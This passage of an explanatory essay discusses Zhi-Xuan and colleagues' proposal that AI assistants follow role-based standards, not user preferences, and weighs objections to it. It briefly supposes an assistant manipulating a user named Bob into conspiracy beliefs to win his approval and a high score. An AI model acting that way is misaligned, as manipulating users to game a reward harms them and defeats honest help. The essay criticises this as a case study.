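Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond by proposing that an AI system follow standards suited to its role rather than preferences, as people expect of a doctor or a teacher. They still accept learning a reward function from choices for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. But they think a general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. It would stay uncertain about what its user wants, and help her understand a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best. It would let her values change through exploration and reflection without manipulating or restricting them, and it might refuse to help her harm other people.

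They argue that developers already do something like this. People who rate chatbot responses usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it, so their ratings are evidence about a standard. The user's preferences still matter because the assistant needs to know them to help her, but it does not aim to maximise them.

A sceptic could reply that this replaces one unsolved problem with another. The ideal assistant allows only acceptable kinds of change, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that it isn't obvious how to identify them. They leave the standards for society to decide. Developers would also have to learn those standards from people's judgments, which, like other judgments, are noisy and change over time. Even in medicine, where professional standards are far older than in AI, doctors and philosophers still disagree about Margo.

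The proposal rules out some bad behaviour. Few people would call an assistant good if it turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist to win his approval, even if its final score were high. Carroll and colleagues are similarly cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. But Alice's request remains difficult. One good assistant might remind her of her earlier instruction, ask whether she still wants the fast food, and order it if she says yes. Another good assistant might refuse because she had asked it to refuse such requests.
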